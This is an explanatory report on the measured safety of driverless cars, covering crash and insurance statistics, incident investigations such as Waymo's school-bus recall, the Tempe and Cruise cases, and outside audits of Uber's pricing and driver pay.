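Insurers have a separate record that doesn't depend on police or company reports. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims, which other people make for damage or injury, over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than the general driving population, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

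The reductions were almost the same, at 86% and 90%, when the study compared the fleet with people driving recent models with modern safety features. This suggests that the fleet's advantage does not come mainly from having newer cars. However, liability claims depend on fault, so they are a weaker measure of crashes that a car helps to cause without being blamed. For example, a car that stops abruptly and gets hit from behind may produce no claim against its owner.

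### Tesla, Zoox and the others

No other company publishes enough mileage data for such a study. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Cruise had 50 crashes that were possibly worth reporting to the police, with or without a human supervisor on board, and Amazon's Zoox had 10, but nobody can turn those counts into rates without enough mileage data. The US order does not apply to roads in China, so it provides no data on Baidu's driverless taxis there.

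Jang included every company by comparing kinds of crash instead of crash rates. A smaller share of driverless cars' crashes involve one vehicle turning across another's path, between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share, and a smaller share involve only one vehicle. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were the car behind about one eighth as often as they were the car in front. This rear-end result held without the dominant company, though the interval then ran from 0 to 0.45. The method can't show whether any fleet crashes more or less often than people do.

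Jang used a language model to classify the crash descriptions, and its classifications tended to follow the companies' view of events. In 26 crashes the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the recorded contact points.

Fortune (2026) calculates that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, which carried human safety monitors, had one reported crash every 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026. TechSpot compares Tesla's record with a human average of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. This is unfair to Tesla because the federal reports include more minor crashes and the human figure counts crashes rather than the vehicles involved. Waymo's driverless cars are a better comparison. They had one reported crash about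 every 134,000 miles in the data of Teoh and colleagues, under rules that made companies report more minor contacts. Tesla's record looks worse, although its mileage is an estimate and nobody has cleaned its crash reports in the same way.

In July 2026 Tesla announced that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if "notable" means anything the police would record, this is weak evidence, because average drivers in Austin would have about 1.3 such crashes over that distance, and none about 27% of the time. Electrek has since reported eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*), but without the miles driven, that count can't show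 how safe the cars are either.

### How many miles without a death

Deaths are what people fear most and the hardest outcome to measure. If a fleet's true rate is λ (lambda) deaths per mile, the chance of none in N miles is

P(no deaths) = e^(−λN)

If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of a fleet driving N miles without a death is e^(−λN). After a record with no deaths, a rate that makes this chance less than 5% is implausible. Setting e^(−λN) to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3.0/N, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 divided by the miles driven.

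*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the death rate for human drivers in the US has been between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At a rate of 1.2, a fleet would need to drive 3/0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death to show that it is safer than human drivers, and 2.5 billion to show that it is ten times safer. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would take another eleven years to reach 2.5 billion.

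Waymo has passed 250 million miles, but that distance is not enough on its own, because the rule assumes no deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving any Level 4 vehicle in the federal reports up to the end of 2024. For the much longer distance driven since then, Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries and does not publish how many of its roughly three crashes in that category were fatal. It says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

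The result also depends on the benchmark. On surface streets in the four urban areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is higher than the national rate partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each driver. At that rate, average drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. The upper bound is 3 for a fleet with no fatal crashes, 4.7 with one, 6.3 with two and 7.8 with three. Only the first two bounds are below six, so Waymo's record would show a lower rate than human drivers' if it included at most one fatal crash, and would leave the question open if it included more.

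### What an update does to the record

Waymo regularly changes its software, but the analysis above treats the fleet as one driver whose ability never changes. Strictly, the count would have to restart after every release. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised the same objection to proving safety by driving.

Waymo replies that researchers commonly pool versions, as in studies of emergency braking across several carmakers, and that its newest miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown. It judges each release before deployment by other means. To show that a new version has fewer serious-injury crashes than people, the fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles (3/0.21) without such a crash. The larger fleet now covers that distance in less than a month. For deaths, it would need 136 million miles even on the more favourable benchmark. That would take about eight months, and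 the software will probably have changed again by then.

Recent versions of Waymo's system don't seem to be less safe than earlier ones. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than average drivers at 170 million miles, and Quartz (2026) reports 94% fewer at 220 million. The latest figure is 95%. These percentages fit Waymo's count of these crashes staying at three, while average drivers would have had about 21 more over the added miles. The count may still rise, because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" until it gets the police report.

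### Empty cars and average drivers

Waymo's injury figures somewhat overstate how safely its cars drive, because the cars often have nobody inside to be hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference in severity: somebody was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, 44% of those with an occupied automated car, and 66% of comparable human crashes. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty seats don't account for the whole benefit.

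The average driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a fleet "safe". Waymo says that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober or professional drivers cover. These are fair reasons to use the average, but the comparison is little help to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful taxi driver.

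Fortune (2026) quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative as writing in Bloomberg that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than a comparable trip with a human driver. His view now looks too sceptical for Waymo's cars on the surface streets of a few mostly warm cities, but it still seems right for other companies and for driving in snow.

### Harm that never becomes a crash

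Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin without hitting anyone, so those violations do not appear in any of these crash rates. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four incident reports, an estimated 1,000 vehicles and no crashes. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo's cars have also driven into flooded streets and hindered emergency vehicles.

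Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data leave out vehicles that weren't touched. That makes the comparison fair, but if a driverless taxi stops in a bike lane and a cyclist swerves around it into the path of a van, the statistics count a crash for the van and none for the taxi.

An average can also improve while risk shifts from one group to another. Front-to-rear crashes make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 48% of Waymo's, so people in the car behind now bear a larger share of the remaining harm, although their absolute risk has fallen. For cyclists, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, but this was based on only three crashes, and the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later figures are much more encouraging, with 9 cyclist injury crashes compared with 65 expected from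 human drivers.

More traffic could cancel part of the gain. The calculation should start from what each Waymo mile replaces. Waymo starts from total driving instead, and argues that it would have to increase this by over 80% to cause more crashes than it prevents. Its injury-crash rate is 18% of the human rate, so crashes fall as long as more than 18% of its miles, including the empty ones, replace miles that somebody would have driven in a car. Trips that replace a taxi easily meet this condition. A trip that replaces a bus ride or a walk adds a car to the street, and part of the extra risk falls on cyclists and pedestrians who don't benefit from the ride. Teoh and colleagues suggest studying how the mileage of robotaxis compares with that of human ride-hailing, which would show part of this effect.

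## Incident investigations

To find out why a car drove past a stopped school bus, investigators have to obtain the video, software records and company documents, and work backwards from what the car did. Statistics can't provide that explanation. Two US federal bodies do most of this work. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, looks for defects that require a recall. The NTSB looks for the probable cause of particular incidents and recommends ways to prevent similar ones.

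### How a defect investigation works

NHTSA often begins with a preliminary evaluation, which examines the scope, cause and danger of a suspected defect. It can then conduct a more detailed engineering analysis. If failures continue after a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to find out whether the remedy was adequate.

The regulator, NHTSA, investigates mainly by sending companies letters of questions. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) made twelve requests to Waymo about school buses. The agency asked for three years of complaints and citations, and video of each incident starting at least 30 seconds before the possible violation. It also asked for the paths that the software had planned for the car and predicted for others, synchronised with the video, and a brief explanation of each decision. A company that fails to answer promptly and fully risks a penalty of up to $27,874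 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

The public learns much less. NHTSA has published Waymo's reply to a similar letter about a Waymo car that struck a child, but the published copy shows only the questions, and every answer is blank.

When a company recalls driverless software, it files a formal report describing the defect and the remedy, but no cars go back to a garage. Waymo owns its whole fleet and updates the software itself, so it can finish the repair before it files. It did this in a recall involving school buses and in the one covered by its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, filed after cars had hit chains and gates.

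### From Atlanta to Austin

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right side of a stopped school bus. The bus's red lights were flashing, its stop arm was out on the left, and a second arm extended from the front to keep children away from the bumper. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then turned right to clear the corner of the bus, left across its front, and left again along its whole left side. It passed the front arm near children who were getting off, and then the stop arm. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that Waymo said the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, the lights and stop sign were not visible from there, and the car kept a safe distance from the children.

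Television footage of the incident led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought it very likely that there had been earlier cases.

Waymo's cars had also illegally passed school buses several times in Austin, but the school district didn't know, and its bus drivers had reported nothing. The district found the violations when the Atlanta case prompted it to review video from its buses' cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD counted 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road when it drove on.

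The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo declined to suspend service. The district also complained that five of the violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which had assured the district that software updates were in place. Waymo installed the update gradually between 5 and 17 November, and the latest violation was on 14 November, so the cars involved may still have had the old software. The five violations therefore don't show that the update failed, but they suggest that Waymo reassured the district too early.

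On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office wrote to Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving at those hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall for that fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December and the company filed it on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles.

### Two instructions in the wrong order

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some of its cars drove on when they should have kept waiting for a school bus. Waymo had designed the cars not to impede priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This is a reasonable goal, since a city with many robotaxis would not want them blocking its bus stops. But the software in a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes determine that the car was impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, and would move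 it out of the way.

This feature had been in the software for some time without causing the problem. The problem began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. Using the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that the car was impeding another vehicle when the car should have waited.

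A ranked rulebook like the one Censi and colleagues tested shows how an error can stay hidden in this way, though Waymo's software may be organised quite differently. Suppose "don't impede a bus" ranks above "stay stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing". While the software predicts that the bus will stay where it is, neither waiting nor driving on violates the first rule, so the second decides and the car waits. Once the software predicts that the bus will try to move, waiting counts as a violation of the first rule and the car drives on. The ranking was wrong all along, but no test would have revealed it until the predictions changed.

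Waymo's remedy makes the car now prioritize staying stopped over moving out of the way. The update included other improvements around school buses, which the company doesn't specify.

### Why "stop for the bus" is hard

The rule against passing a stopped school bus is simple, but software has to apply it together with all the other traffic rules, some of which conflict with it. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes how Waymo's cars learned to cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, because drivers also shouldn't obstruct traffic. A stopped school bus is also a large vehicle blocking a lane, but the same manoeuvre is illegal there, so each exception that helps the cars avoid obstructing traffic needs its own exception for cases like this.

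The rule on stopping for school buses also has several parts. Texas law requires drivers both to stop and to remain stopped, and cars running the faulty software often stopped but then drove on too soon. For its inquiry, NHTSA had to define four versions of the offence: passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload, one that is doing so, one that is finishing, and one whose stop arm is out at any other time. A car must recognise these situations from wherever it is, which may be a driveway on the wrong side of the bus.

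In December, Waymo collected data on Austin's school buses, apparently to help its cars recognise the buses' signals and respond to them, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The cars committed further violations afterwards. Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the school district's police, told the Tribune that the Waymos "were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

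The comparison is a little unfair because it sets individual drivers against a whole fleet. Nineteen different people could each pass a bus once without anybody reoffending. But Pickford has a point about tickets. A fine gives a person a reason to be more careful, while a robotaxi will behave the same way until engineers find and fix the software fault. The fix then improves every car in the fleet at once, which a ticket can't do for human drivers.

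### What the fix left behind

Austin's count of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses had risen to 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The five new incidents in eight weeks amount to fewer than 1.5 a week, though schools were closed for part of that time. The NTSB is investigating incidents on 12 and 14 January. In the first, a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports another incident on 25 March.

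On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. It had found that most of the incidents reported during its evaluation happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. NHTSA will use the query to look for the causes of those later incidents and assess whether the remedy was adequate. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency has kept the total number confidential, and Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March.

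Most of the incidents came after the update, so it did not end the problem. It may still have reduced the rate, because the period after it was much longer and the fleet was driving more. Suppose the cars passed 20 stopped school buses in the 13 school weeks before the update, at two million miles a week, and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it, at four million miles a week. Three fifths of the incidents would then have come after the update, yet the rate would have fallen from 0.77 to 0.21 per million miles. The two incident counts are invented because the real ones are secret. A much better measure than incidents per mile would be incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each car had, but outsiders can't calculate that rate.

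Waymo's lack of citations since March is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to notice the violation. Austin noticed the first violations only by reviewing video, and schools were closed in the summer.

The cause of the early incidents that Waymo has traced is fairly well established, because the company found the fault in its own software and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing one. It links 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The fault explains other incidents less well. FOX 7 Austin reports that Austin's count starts with the first week of classes in August, but Waymo didn't broadly deploy the release it blames until mid-September, so the earliest violations may have had another cause. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations, according to Bot Mutiny. The Atlanta car that prompted the inquiry may not have detected the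 signals, if Waymo's account of that incident is right. The causes of most of the later incidents and of the remote assistant's mistake have not been established.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's experimental software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB published its findings in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Accounts in Bus & Motorcoach News and *Blind Spot* give the sequence before the impact:

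1. At 5.6 seconds, the software detected her. It never correctly classified her as a pedestrian and kept changing its label for her. Each change reset the tracking, so the software didn't recognise that she was moving into the car's path.
2. At 1.5 seconds, she was partly in the car's lane. The software took her for a stationary object and planned to swerve round her.
3. A moment later it identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped that plan.
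4. At 1.2 seconds, the car was travelling at 40 mph. Uber had disabled emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow gradually.
5. At 0.2 seconds, it alerted the safety driver.

Braking in the last stage, 1.2 seconds, could still have slowed the car from 40 mph to about 10 mph, assuming it braked at 7 m/s² over the roughly 21 metres a car covers in that time at 40 mph. Uber's engineers disabled the emergency response because a car that brakes hard for no reason can get hit from behind, but disabling it left the safety driver as the only protection in an emergency.

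The safety driver was looking down. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she said she had been monitoring the software's display and that neither of her phones was in use. The full investigation found that she had been glancing towards her phone, and Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video. This discrepancy is a reason for caution about preliminary reports, which are all the NTSB has so far published on Waymo's school-bus and child cases.

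The board also found that Uber's test operation had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff (Streetsblog California, 2019). Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking. Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber had not programmed the software to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. This was the most avoidable mistake, because people cross this way everywhere, and pedestrians had crossed at that spot before.

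### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It then classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging the woman 20 feet underneath it (Fortune, 2024).

Leaving the traffic lane is often the right way to reach a minimal risk condition after a minor collision. It was a terrible choice here because the software had lost track of the woman. The safety of a fallback depends on how accurately the software represents the scene, and that representation is most likely to be wrong in a crash. A car that has just hit someone should stay where it is if it can't locate that person.

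Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the case, and Cruise (2024) filed the report with the California regulator. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents, according to *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024). Much of their work concerned Cruise's meetings with city, state and federal officials the day after the accident. By then, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise says its staff didn't mention it because they meant to play the full video and let the "video speak for itself". But poor connections kept some officials from seeing the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

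ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that the lawyers found no proof that Cruise meant to deceive the regulators. They blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators (quoted in Fortune, 2024). An outside engineer with the car's data could have found that the impact was misclassified, but the lawyers needed interviews and internal messages to find out who knew what before the meetings.

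Bryant Walker Smith of Stanford CIS points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its commissioned report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. The finding about intent therefore deserves less weight than it would from an independent body. The criticisms of Cruise's management are easier to believe because they go against the interests of a paying client.

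### Santa Monica, 2026

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and hurried across the road. An empty Waymo car hit her. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the Waymo car was traveling at 17 mph before it braked. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) quotes Waymo's account that the girl came from behind a double-parked SUV and the car slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her.

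If the figures are right, the car reacted well. But a driver can also avoid a crash by approaching more slowly, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) asks whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around. A short calculation shows why this matters. Braking at a constant rate over a fixed distance always takes the same amount off the square of the speed:

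17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9

The same braking over the same distance would therefore have stopped a car travelling at 15 mph. This estimate is rough, and a car at another speed would also have reached the spot at a different time. Still, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier might have prevented the collision.

The NTSB's account also differs from Waymo's in describing a queue of five cars at the stop sign outside the school, with the girl getting out of the fifth. This matters for judging the car's caution, because a parent driving past would expect a door to open. It is not publicly known whether Waymo's software treats such a queue as a warning, and neither agency has given a cause.

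### Which kind of failure

The table sorts the cases by the four ways an automated vehicle can depart from people's intentions. It also includes a July 2026 recall, described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The recall came after cars drove at speed into motorway construction zones. Six cars did so in Phoenix in April, and seven near San Francisco on a single day in May.

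| Case | Goal stated wrongly | Learned something else | Misread the scene | Supervising human failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, incidents Waymo has traced | Yes: clearing the way came before waiting | Unknown | Yes: the car thought it was impeding a vehicle | No evidence |
| School buses, after the update | Open | Open | Open | In one case, a wrong answer |
| Construction zones | Probably: avoiding other hazards came first | Unknown | Yes: cars missed closure signs | No evidence |
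| Tempe | Yes: no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| San Francisco | Unknown | Unknown | Yes: wrong type of impact | No evidence |
| Santa Monica | Open: possibly too little caution near schools | Open | Open | No evidence |

Most of the cases with a known cause have more than one cause. In Tempe, Herzberg might have been saved by a more accurate classification of her, working emergency brakes or an attentive driver. An investigator who stopped at the first cause would have recommended only one of these changes.

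No investigation described here has established that a system learned something other than its stated goal, though investigations may miss such cases. An investigator can find a disabled brake or a wrong priority in a design document, but unintended behavior that a network learned in training leaves no such trace. Waymo doesn't disclose whether the prediction change behind the school-bus incidents came from new training.

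Cruise's meetings with officials don't fit any column because the four failures concern how a car comes to do the wrong thing. In the meetings, Cruise's staff failed to report what the car had done to the officials who were supposed to respond to it.

### From report to repair

A company can act on its own findings long before the authorities finish investigating. Waymo detected its first known case of the school-bus fault on 22 September, found the mechanism in October and had updated the whole fleet by 17 November. For the construction-zone fault, it went further and restricted motorway driving until it had a remedy. The update helps the cars recognise construction zones, gives the zones a higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo had refused a similar pause around Austin's schools. The two cases differ, because driving through motorway roadworks at speed is plainly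 dangerous, and the company believed that its updated cars already handled school buses better than people do. But the district had asked only for a pause of about eight hours on school days, and later events made its request look reasonable.

The two recalls, seven months apart, each corrected a wrong order of priorities. Moving one rule above another fixes the case that investigators found but leaves every other pair of rules unchanged. A more thorough response would list the pairs of goals that can conflict near children, roadworks or emergency vehicles, and test each pair after every change to the predictions. Neither recall report mentions such a review.

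Uber also changed its software after the Tempe crash. It told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is limited evidence of how the software would handle other situations, because engineers who know exactly what happened in a crash can usually build software that would have coped with it.

Federal rules change more slowly. The NTSB adopted its Tempe report 20 months after the crash. It recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing automated vehicles on public roads, and that the agency set up a process to evaluate these assessments (NHTSA's reply, 2020). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report on the Austin cases to take 12 to 24 months. By then, the Waymo software that passed the school buses will be many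 versions out of date.

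## Audits of ride-hailing and navigation platforms

NHTSA can demand a company's records after a crash, but a driver who thinks a ride-hailing app pays too little cannot. Drivers, journalists and researchers therefore audit the platforms from outside, by collecting the results of many decisions, such as fares, payments and suspensions, and looking for patterns. These audits can show fairly well what happened to the people in them, but they show less reliably why it happened, because the company keeps its software and most of its data private.

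### How the software decides

A platform first forecasts how many people will want rides in each area over the next few minutes, mostly from past requests at similar times. The forecast helps it set prices and tell drivers where they are likely to find work. When requests arrive, the software has to decide which car goes to which passenger. Let x_ij be 1 if driver i gets passenger j and 0 if not, and let w_ij be the value the platform puts on that pairing. The software chooses the x's to

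maximise the sum of w_ij × x_ij

with at most one passenger per driver and one driver per passenger. Computers solve this quickly. The result depends on what the company chooses as w.

Suppose two drivers are free and three people want a ride. Driver A has earned £90 today and driver B has earned £60. For simplicity, drivers keep the whole fare. The table shows how many minutes each driver needs to reach each passenger.

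| | Passenger 1 (£8 fare) | Passenger 2 (£12 fare) | Passenger 3 (£30 fare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Driver B | 4 | 3 | 12 |

Three reasonable goals lead to three different matches:

| Goal | A gets | B gets | Total wait | Total fares | A's and B's earnings today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest wait | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 | 5 min | £20 | £98 and £72 |
| Highest revenue | Passenger 3 | Passenger 2 | 12 min | £42 | £120 and £72 |
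| Most equal earnings | Passenger 1 | Passenger 3 | 14 min | £38 | £98 and £90 |

For revenue, w is the fare. For waiting time, w is minus the number of minutes, and the software also needs an instruction to use both drivers, because otherwise it could reduce the total wait to zero by sending no cars. Equal earnings depend on both drivers' totals, so the software has to compare whole matches instead of adding up separate values.

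The equal-earnings goal is also slightly wrong. It gives A the £8 passenger because that narrows the gap, even though A could take the £12 passenger without reducing B's earnings. A better rule would first raise the lower earner's total as far as possible, then raise the other's. It would bring in £42, as much as the revenue rule, but the two passengers would wait a total of 17 minutes.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* that Uber's fares in the United Kingdom once depended on distance and time, and that Uber kept a fixed 20%, later 25%, of each fare. In early 2023, Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary independently, depending on where and when the trip takes place, the chance that somebody cancels, and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

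The software can also help decide who may work. Drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, went to court to get information about its "fraud probability score", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of their case.

### What 258 drivers' records showed

Data protection law in the UK and the EU lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, made such requests for Uber drivers, and 258 drivers gave their records to Binns and colleagues. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024 and included passengers' fares, which Uber had stopped showing to drivers.

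The table compares average hourly pay in the year before dynamic pricing with the year after. The figures allow for inflation but not for fuel, insurance and other costs.

| Hours counted | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time available for work, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time driving to or with a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

An employment tribunal counted waiting as work, while Uber prefers the narrower definition, which excludes it. Dividing the first row by the second suggests that drivers spent about 60% of their available time on jobs before the change and 53% after it. Most of the fall in pay therefore came from longer waits rather than lower pay per job. Some drivers blamed the waits on a wave of new recruits. If they are right, a different pricing formula might have helped them only a little. Binns and colleagues acknowledge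 that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic and the number of drivers.

Drivers' waiting time also costs Uber nothing, since it pays them only for time on a job. A platform that keeps many unpaid drivers nearby can offer passengers shorter waits at the drivers' expense.

The change affected drivers unequally. Of 114 drivers with records throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had previously earned similar amounts, worked similar hours and had similar experience, though the drivers whose pay rose accepted slightly more of the trips they were offered. Some drivers suspect that the software penalises refusals by sending fewer offers, but the records don't show whether it does. Average hourly pay across the 114 drivers fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper calls this a larger drop than in the full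 sample, but it is 8%, compared with 14% for the full sample. The paper could still be right if the two pay averages aren't adjusted for inflation.

Uber's average share of fares can be misleading. The mean stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half. Its share tended to be higher on more expensive trips. For example, if Uber took 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average rate would be 25%, but it would keep £17 of the £50 total, or 34%.

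Binns and colleagues also calculate that the amount Uber keeps per hour a driver spends on trips, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. This figure needs more caution because the earlier period includes 2020, when the commission was still 20%. UK prices also rose by roughly a quarter between the two periods, and the researchers mention no adjustment for inflation in the comparison.

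The evidence that pay became unpredictable is weaker still. The researchers trained a model on one year's trips and used it to predict another year's pay. On their scale, 1 is a perfect prediction, and anything below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 when predicting 2022 pay, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. Part of that drop may come from the model or from changes in Uber's files, because a model trained on 2017 trips still scored 0.79 for 2023. Training on 2023 trips gave a score of 0.89 for 2024, which suggests that drivers could learn the new pattern.

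### Uber's reply and the missing data

Uber told the BBC that it did not "recognise the figures" (*Uber fares up despite driver income decline*). It said that drivers see their likely earnings before accepting a trip and get a weekly summary of how the money was split, and that its average share had been stable for several years. A stable average is consistent with the mean in the audit, but it doesn't address the finding about expensive trips.

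The BBC reports that Worker Info Exchange commissioned the study, while Binns and colleagues describe a partnership in which drivers helped choose the questions. The drivers volunteered, so the sample may overrepresent those with a grievance. It is small compared with Uber's 100,000 UK drivers, although its mix of men and women is similar to the trade's.

Uber's files also contained no usable passenger fares from February 2022 until dynamic pricing began, so nobody outside the company can compare its share just before and after the change. The files had no trip numbers either, so the researchers had to match fares to payments by timestamp. Auditing the causes would require data on how many passengers and drivers were available at each moment, which only Uber has.

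American estimates of Uber's share are higher. Newser's *Uber's Algorithm Shift Great for Uber, Not Drivers or Riders* reports that Len Sherman of Columbia Business School found that the share rose from 32% to 42% between 2022 and late 2024. *Uber's Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) describes a later analysis by Sherman that put it above 50% in some cities. That analysis covers about 50,000 trips but only three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, so it is weak evidence about drivers in general.

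Uber disputes the estimates and reports an average take rate of 21% for the third quarter of 2025, according to Feedbagel's *Uber's take rate exceeds 50% in some cities, driver study finds*. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. In the weekly averages that Uber shows UK drivers, it subtracts discounts and fees owed to others from its own share. Suppose a passenger's full fare is £20, the driver gets £12, and discounts and fees take £4. An auditor who ignores those deductions would calculate Uber's share as 40%, while Uber could report 20%. If Uber published the parts of each fare, people could base the debate on the same figure.

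### Different prices for the same trip

Passengers can audit fares more directly, because several people can request the same trip at once. Consumer Reports had 174 volunteers price more than 40 routes on Uber and Lyft at nearly the same moment, and they received several different prices for every route. On the 30 routes priced remotely, the median gap between the highest and lowest price groups was 42.4%, revised from 50% in an earlier version of the Consumer Reports article.

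Some volunteers had discounts, so the gap doesn't prove that the software estimated what each person was willing to pay. To test that, an auditor would need to know what the company knew about each volunteer, or to change one detail of an account at a time.

Binns and colleagues mention an earlier audit that found passenger fares differed between neighbourhoods. Such differences can arise even if the software has no data on who lives in each area. If few drivers wait in a neighbourhood, pick-ups take longer and prices may rise, so residents pay more whatever the designers intended. Without data on drivers and requests in each area, an auditor can measure the gap but can't tell how much of it the pricing rule caused.

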